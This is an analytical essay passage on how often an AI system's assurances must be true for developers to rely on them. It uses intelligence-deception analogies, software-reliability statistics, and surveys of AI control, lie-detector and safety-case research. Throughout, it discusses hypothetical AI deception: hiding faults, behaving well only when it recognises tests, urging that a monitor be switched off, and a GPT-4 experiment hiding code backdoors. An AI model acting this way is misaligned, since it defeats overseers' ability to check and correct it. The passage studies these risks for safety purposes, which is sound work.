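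Asking only about Garbo's own motives would have misled the Germans, because he seemed to be a paid and committed supporter. They also needed to ask who would benefit if they acted on his report. The Allies would clearly benefit if German divisions stayed at Calais. That didn't prove the report false, but it meant a mistake would do the Germans so much harm that a good record on smaller matters was not enough reason to act on it.

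People know less about what an AI might want than about a refugee's need for a residence permit, and a model's hidden goal could be as odd as putting chocolate in recipes. It is easier to ask who would benefit if they acted on the report, because that requires no theory of the model's mind. If an AI recommends switching off a monitor, following the advice would reduce oversight whatever the reason for it. Developers can also vary the incentive, which no agency could easily do with Curveball. They might ask one copy of the model for a report when its answer will decide whether the model is released, ask another when the answer seems to decide nothing, and compare the two reports. The comparison could fail if the model recognises it as a test.

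### Limiting what rests on one source

The commission doubted that anyone should have based so broad a conclusion on one man, Curveball, whom the Americans had never met, even if there had been no warnings. Most of the people involved didn't know that the conclusion depended on him alone. The division chief who heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought it "no big deal" because he could not imagine that the case had no other basis.

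An agency can find out whether it depends on a source by asking what would remain without it. The official who convened the December meeting understood that without Curveball the biological assessment would have one other human source, "but not much more". He still sided with the analyst, so knowing about the dependence did not lead anyone to reduce it. The rule works only if somebody has the authority to lower the stated confidence or delay the decision.

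Military commanders limit their dependence on sources more routinely, by preparing for several possibilities. Daniel and colleagues note that the Germans expected the main attack at Calais but kept forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. This gave them some protection, but their strongest reserves were still in the wrong place when they were most needed. Spreading forces also leaves fewer troops in each place, which a deceiver can exploit. In the plan that included the Normandy deception, the Allies threatened landings from Norway to the eastern Mediterranean, and Germany held troops in Norway and the Balkans that it needed in France.

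To check whether a decision depends on trusting an AI, developers would have to set aside its final report, the tests it wrote, the logs it could have altered, the summaries other models made from its work, and the opinions of its copies, then ask whether the remaining evidence justified the decision. Good records make this easier than it is in an intelligence agency. But where an AI does work that people can't follow, very little evidence may remain, and developers would have to wait, choose a smaller step, or accept that they were relying on the AI's word.

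## How reliable would an AI's honesty have to be?

When developers have little to go on except an AI's word, they can still work out how often that word would have to be true. Say that an action, such as releasing a system, brings a benefit B if all is well and a loss L if there is a hidden fault, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance that a fault remains after the AI has given its assurance, acting pays on average when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. That is the case when

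p < B / (B + L)

If a fault would do 1,000 times as much harm as success would do good, the probability of a fault has to be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, for the expected good to exceed the expected harm.

Bayes' rule, which earlier gave the chance of a fault after an assurance, also gives the highest miss rate that keeps p within this limit:

highest miss rate = (1 − false-admission rate) × (chance of no fault ÷ chance of a fault) × (B ÷ L)

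If the two chances before the AI reports are 90% and 10%, and the false-admission rate is 1%, the limit is 0.99 × 9 × 0.001, or about 0.9%. The AI could hide or overlook at most eight of every 1,000 faults.

The limit varies enormously with the stakes and with how likely a fault was to begin with.

| Loss compared with benefit | Fault 1% likely beforehand | Fault 10% likely | Fault 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
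| 10 times | no limit | 89% | 9.9% |
| 100 times | 98% | 8.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 times | 9.8% | 0.89% | 0.099% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0098% | 0.00089% | 0.000099% |

The first cell has no limit because developers would act there without asking the AI. In the third row, if a better way of building the system cut the chance of a fault from 10% to 1%, developers could accept an AI that misses eleven times as large a share of faults. Careful engineering can therefore partly substitute for honesty.

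Unfortunately, eagerness to act can also raise the acceptable miss rate. A company that feared losing its lead might set B ten times higher, which would raise the acceptable rate from 0.9% to 8.9% without making the AI any more honest. Most of the people who would suffer the loss have no say in the company's estimate of B.

These limits apply to the miss rate in critical cases, which includes faults the AI doesn't know about as well as those it lies about. A perfectly honest AI that knows of only 99% of its faults would still miss 1%, just over the 0.9% limit. On difficult work, an AI may know too little about its own faults for people to rely on its word alone, even if it never lies.

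### Adding a second check

Developers could instead act only if the AI gives an assurance and a separate check also finds nothing. If that check misses 20% of faults, whatever the AI says about them, the AI's own miss rate can be five times as high, about 4.5%. This ignores the check's false alarms, which would change the figure slightly. With two independent checks of this quality the limit rises to 22%, and with three the developers no longer need the AI's assurance.

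The gain depends on how the check performs when the AI gives a false assurance. A check that misses 20% of all faults could easily miss 80% of the faults in those cases, for example because the AI hides only faults that are hard to see. The limit is then about 1.1%, barely better than with no second check. Testers who measured the check on ordinary faults would find a 20% miss rate and wrongly conclude that the limit was 4.5%.

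### Three uses for the same AI

People who use an AI's admissions only as leads verify each one. Suppose an investigation takes a day and finding a fault saves five days. Investigating an admission is then worthwhile if more than 20% of admissions are correct. If the chance of a fault is 10% before any admission, and the AI falsely admits a fault in 1% of cases where there is none, its admissions are worth investigating even if it conceals almost 98% of its faults.

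| Use | What people act on | Highest acceptable miss rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of leads | Admissions, after checking them | 98% |
| One check among several | An assurance, if a second check also finds nothing | 4.5% if the checks are independent, 1.1% if the second misses 80% of the AI's false assurances |
| Sole certificate | An assurance alone | 0.9% |

When an AI's admissions are used as leads, the false-admission rate matters far more. If that rate rises to 20%, the admissions are worth following up only if the AI conceals no more than 55% of its faults. If the false-admission rate is above 44%, they aren't worth following up however many real faults the AI reports.

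Dietz and colleagues used an adapter to build an honest persona that missed 3.4% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of good ones. Whether that is reliable enough depends on the use. The experiment did not test critical faults, but if the persona did as well on them, it would be an excellent source of leads. It would also be reliable enough to serve as one of two independent checks, where it could miss up to about 4.3% of faults. As the sole basis for certification, it would miss about four times as many as allowed.

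A team can start to rely on an AI's honesty in a new way without deciding to. Engineers who have found an AI's admissions helpful for a year may begin to treat a week without admissions as proof that the work is sound, even though they have tested only whether the admissions help them find problems and not whether the AI admits every problem.

### How many honest answers would prove it?

If an AI's miss rate is m, the chance that it admits n faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ m. Developers who run n trials without a false assurance can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

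Supporting a limit of 4.5% on the rate of false assurances requires about 65 trials without a false assurance, a limit of 0.9% requires about 330, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. A single false assurance in n trials raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the 0.9% limit would then require roughly 530 trials. An AI that only supplies leads needs no such trials, since its users can count how many of its leads turn out to be right.

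A trial counts only if something is wrong, the AI has a chance to hide it, and the testers know the truth. If a tenth of tasks contain a fault, 330 useful trials take 3,300 ordinary tasks, and someone has to find every fault in them by other means. Planting faults is quicker. But if the 330 trials are variations on 30 scenarios, and the AI either lies throughout a scenario or not at all, the testers in effect have 30 trials and an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of lying.

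The trials also have to resemble the critical cases, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what those cases will look like. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into tests that help with the next model, but those tests could be written only after the failures had occurred.

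An AI that recognises tests can defeat the rule completely. If the developers think there is a 1% chance that their AI would pass every trial and then lie about the real fault, clean trials can't lower that 1%, because such an AI would produce them too. However many trials they run, the developers should therefore expect a miss rate of at least 1% in real use, which is over the 0.9% limit.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

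Engineers faced a similar problem when computers took over safety-critical work in aircraft and power stations. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil airliners. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

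Testing can't establish anything close to the reliability required. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who begins with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for a time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Anyone who wants to claim a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe the claim before testing begins. By the same logic, a few hundred honest answers could do very little to support a claim that an AI lies once in a million critical cases, and nearly all of the confidence would have to come from somewhere else.

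Correcting each failure as it appears helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose developers removed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and for safety-critical software there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make things. Developers who retrain an AI each time they catch it lying will probably face both problems.

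A good development record can also give confidence, but again only enough to support modest claims. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If a training method had produced ten honest models out of ten, the eleventh would have about an 8% chance of not being honest. Combining a good record with clean tests gives more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini do not expect a dramatic improvement.

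By the same formula, developers need fewer trials if they care only about the average outcome and don't need 95% confidence. If they initially treat all possible miss rates as equally likely, their best estimate of the miss rate after n clean trials is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which falls below 0.9% after about 110 trials. But this estimate assumes that every trial is like the real case, so it doesn't account for an AI that behaves well only in trials.

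Very reliable systems can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this only after running many copies for a long time. An AI could likewise be honest enough for a critical decision even if nobody could show it in time.

Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their message still held, but they shifted its emphasis. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated test runs possible, so the number of tests was less often the obstacle. Doubts about whether the tests were sound had become more important, including whether the program that marks the results could be wrong. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they replied that they had never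 proposed one. What people can claim, and how confidently, depends on the system and the evidence.

They also separate evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it contains no faults. Good design and mathematical proof mostly provide the second kind. The distinction could matter a great deal for honesty, because an argument about how an AI works might support the claim that it never lies without providing an estimate of how often it lies. One could make this kind of argument for the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, which would have no stake in how people use its estimates. Developers who were 99.5% sure that an AI never lied could put its rate of lying at 0.5% at most, even if they assumed that it would otherwise lie every time. That would leave 0.4 percentage points of the 0.9% limit for honest mistakes, but being 99.5% sure would be hard to justify.

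When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini say the choices are to use the system with limited confidence, not to use it, or to accept, at least at first, a less demanding requirement. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and say engineers should not disguise it by overstating the evidence.

### The case for near-perfection

Some researchers require honesty to hold even in the worst case. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu took this approach in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it would not do so by default. Wang and colleagues cite this problem as the theoretical basis for their experiments. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that the owners can see only through cameras. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the picture may look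 normal even though the AI knows the diamond is gone. The owners want to train the AI to tell them when this happens.

Christiano and his co-authors test each proposed training method by looking for a plausible story in which it fails. In most of these stories, the method produces an AI that reports what a person would conclude from the pictures. They go back to work if they find even one such story, even if the method might succeed in most cases. This standard is a way of doing research, and it doesn't imply that a method that usually works is useless. But there is a good reason for it, because when nobody can check the answers to the questions that matter, nobody can measure how often a method works on them. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues, described at the start, is a negative result on the same problem.

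Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will have to align a sufficiently dangerous AI correctly on the first critical try, because failure would leave nobody alive to try again. He is writing about alignment in general, but the point also applies to an AI's assurances. If an AI told the truth about 10,000 bugs but lied about whether it would seize control, that one lie could be enough to cause such a failure.

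The break-even rule is a weaker guide when the loss is irreversible. A developer who acted on 1,000 assurances, each as likely to be false as the limit allows when L = 1,000 B, would have a 63% chance of suffering the loss at least once. The benefits of the other decisions would make up for a ruined product, but not for the end of human control, which would also forfeit every later benefit. People who accept this argument either make L so large that the limit falls to a few in a million or reject the calculation and refuse to act on any assurance.

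Some critics doubt that catching lies would help much even if it worked. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which graded no AI company above C− for existential safety, question the reliance on reading models' internal workings and written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". This objection is strongest when a lie takes effect at once. It is weaker when the lie is caught before release, even by an hour, because the harm can still be prevented.

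### The case for settling for less

Evans wants AI systems to be robustly honest and truthful, but thinks that requiring them never to state a falsehood is probably too strict. For example, a model may misunderstand a newly coined word, and nobody could blame it. He suggests that developers could require models to correct errors quickly once somebody points them out. This works well for mistakes that a user can notice, but doesn't protect against a false assurance that nobody questions.

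Wang and colleagues raised average honesty to 65% with their honesty techniques. They consider the resulting confessions clearly useful for auditing, as long as auditors can follow them up. They say more research is needed to show whether the methods are strong enough for practical applications, and they are unsure whether developers could safely use a model's honest verdicts as part of its training reward.

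They also considered using lie detectors to search large collections of conversations. When they ran the detectors on replies to ordinary requests, most flagged around 5% of them, and some of the flagged replies did contain errors. They think it plausible, though not certain, that detectors of this quality would be useful. For example, in a hypothetical collection of 100,000 replies containing 100 serious lies, a detector that catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies would produce about 5,075 flags. About one in 63 flagged replies would be a serious lie, compared with one in 1,000 of all replies. This would help reviewers find lies, but the detector would miss 20 of them, so its results would be poor evidence that the unflagged replies contained no serious lies.

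Another argument is that anything that makes deception harder to keep up has value. To hide a fault, an AI may have to lie in its report, then to an auditor, then in answer to a fresh copy's questions about the log. If it lies 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, its chance of lying in answer to all 45 questions is below 0.9%, so even this very dishonest AI would meet the strictest limit in the example. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to lie could often identify their own lies in another context, which gives the argument some support. The argument fails if the AI's lies follow a settled policy, or if it needs to lie only once.

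Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and their co-authors went further in *AI Control* (2023) and did not rely on the model's honesty at all. They had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide backdoors in some of them, and used a weaker but trusted model and a small amount of human review to catch the backdoors. They measured how often a backdoor got through and how much useful work remained. On this approach, a safeguard is worth having if it makes successful deception less likely without losing more useful work than the developers can accept, even if it doesn't reach a set threshold of reliability.

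In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Samuel Bowman of Anthropic accepts that developers may not know how to align an early, very capable AI with confidence. He argues that they should therefore set up many largely independent ways to detect misalignment, and when one gives a warning, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. An AI's answers about itself could be one of these checks even if they weren't especially reliable.

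Retraining after the bumpers catch a deceptive model reduces the risk only so far. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and the bumpers catch 90% of the deceptive models and pass every honest one. If developers retrain until a model passes, the one they keep has a 9% chance of being deceptive, down from 50%. Allowing more attempts doesn't lower that chance, because developers stop at the first model that passes. If nine in ten runs produce a deceptive model, the chance is 47%.

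### Arguing the whole case at once

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine such arguments in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and examines how it could apply to advanced AI. Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety was probably out of reach, but that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

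In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run, in which a frontier model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

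OpenAI's guidelines rely little on what the model says. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend records that a model can't alter, strong containment, and live monitoring that can pause a run before it leads to harm. They also ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which training can't continue. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. A veto is sensible when the evidence is weak, because the managers who approve a run may all have relied on the same flawed report.

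OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is close to Bowman's position. It describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more heavily on containment and monitoring. But part of the monitoring depends on a kind of partial honesty. OpenAI explains that its monitors' task is easier when a model states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The company is in effect using that reasoning as an honest channel and treating it as one check among several.

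*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 1 December 2026), a Greek report, covers a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI. They want companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. The tests for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. By the same reasoning, perfect honesty might not be enough, because an AI could truthfully explain its plan to people who couldn't follow the explanation.

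### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute disappears once each side says what it wants the AI's honesty for. The owners of the vault have only the AI's answer, so they need that answer to be a guarantee. The auditors that Wang and colleagues have in mind can ask for recipes and look for chocolate, so they need leads they can check. Bowman needs a warning from at least one of many sources. Someone who calls 65% honesty useful and someone who calls 99% honesty inadequate could therefore agree on every figure in the table of three uses.

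They would still disagree about some facts, such as how often layers of protection fail together. Three bumpers that each independently missed 10% of deceptive models would cut the 9% in the earlier example to about 0.1%. If a tenth of each bumper's misses had a common cause, the figure would be about 1%. The evidence on programs and language models that make the same mistakes favours the pessimists, though it doesn't show how large the overlap would be for lies.

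The reliability needed also depends on how many lies a dangerous deception takes. If an AI has to hide its purpose for months while being questioned by people who follow up small inconsistencies, a modest rate of honest answers would probably expose it. If it can behave well until one decision and then give one false assurance, months of earlier questioning provide no protection. An AI seems more likely to need long concealment if it is sabotaging research or gathering resources, and more likely to need only one lie if it has already found a flaw that nobody else can see.

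The most important factual question may be how long an AI's honesty will be useful for anything besides the certificate. A lead is valuable only while somebody can follow it up, and a second check helps only while the checker can understand the work. If AI systems become too advanced for either, developers who at first needed an AI to admit one fault in fifty would need it to admit more than 99 in 100, and they would no longer be able to find out whether it did.
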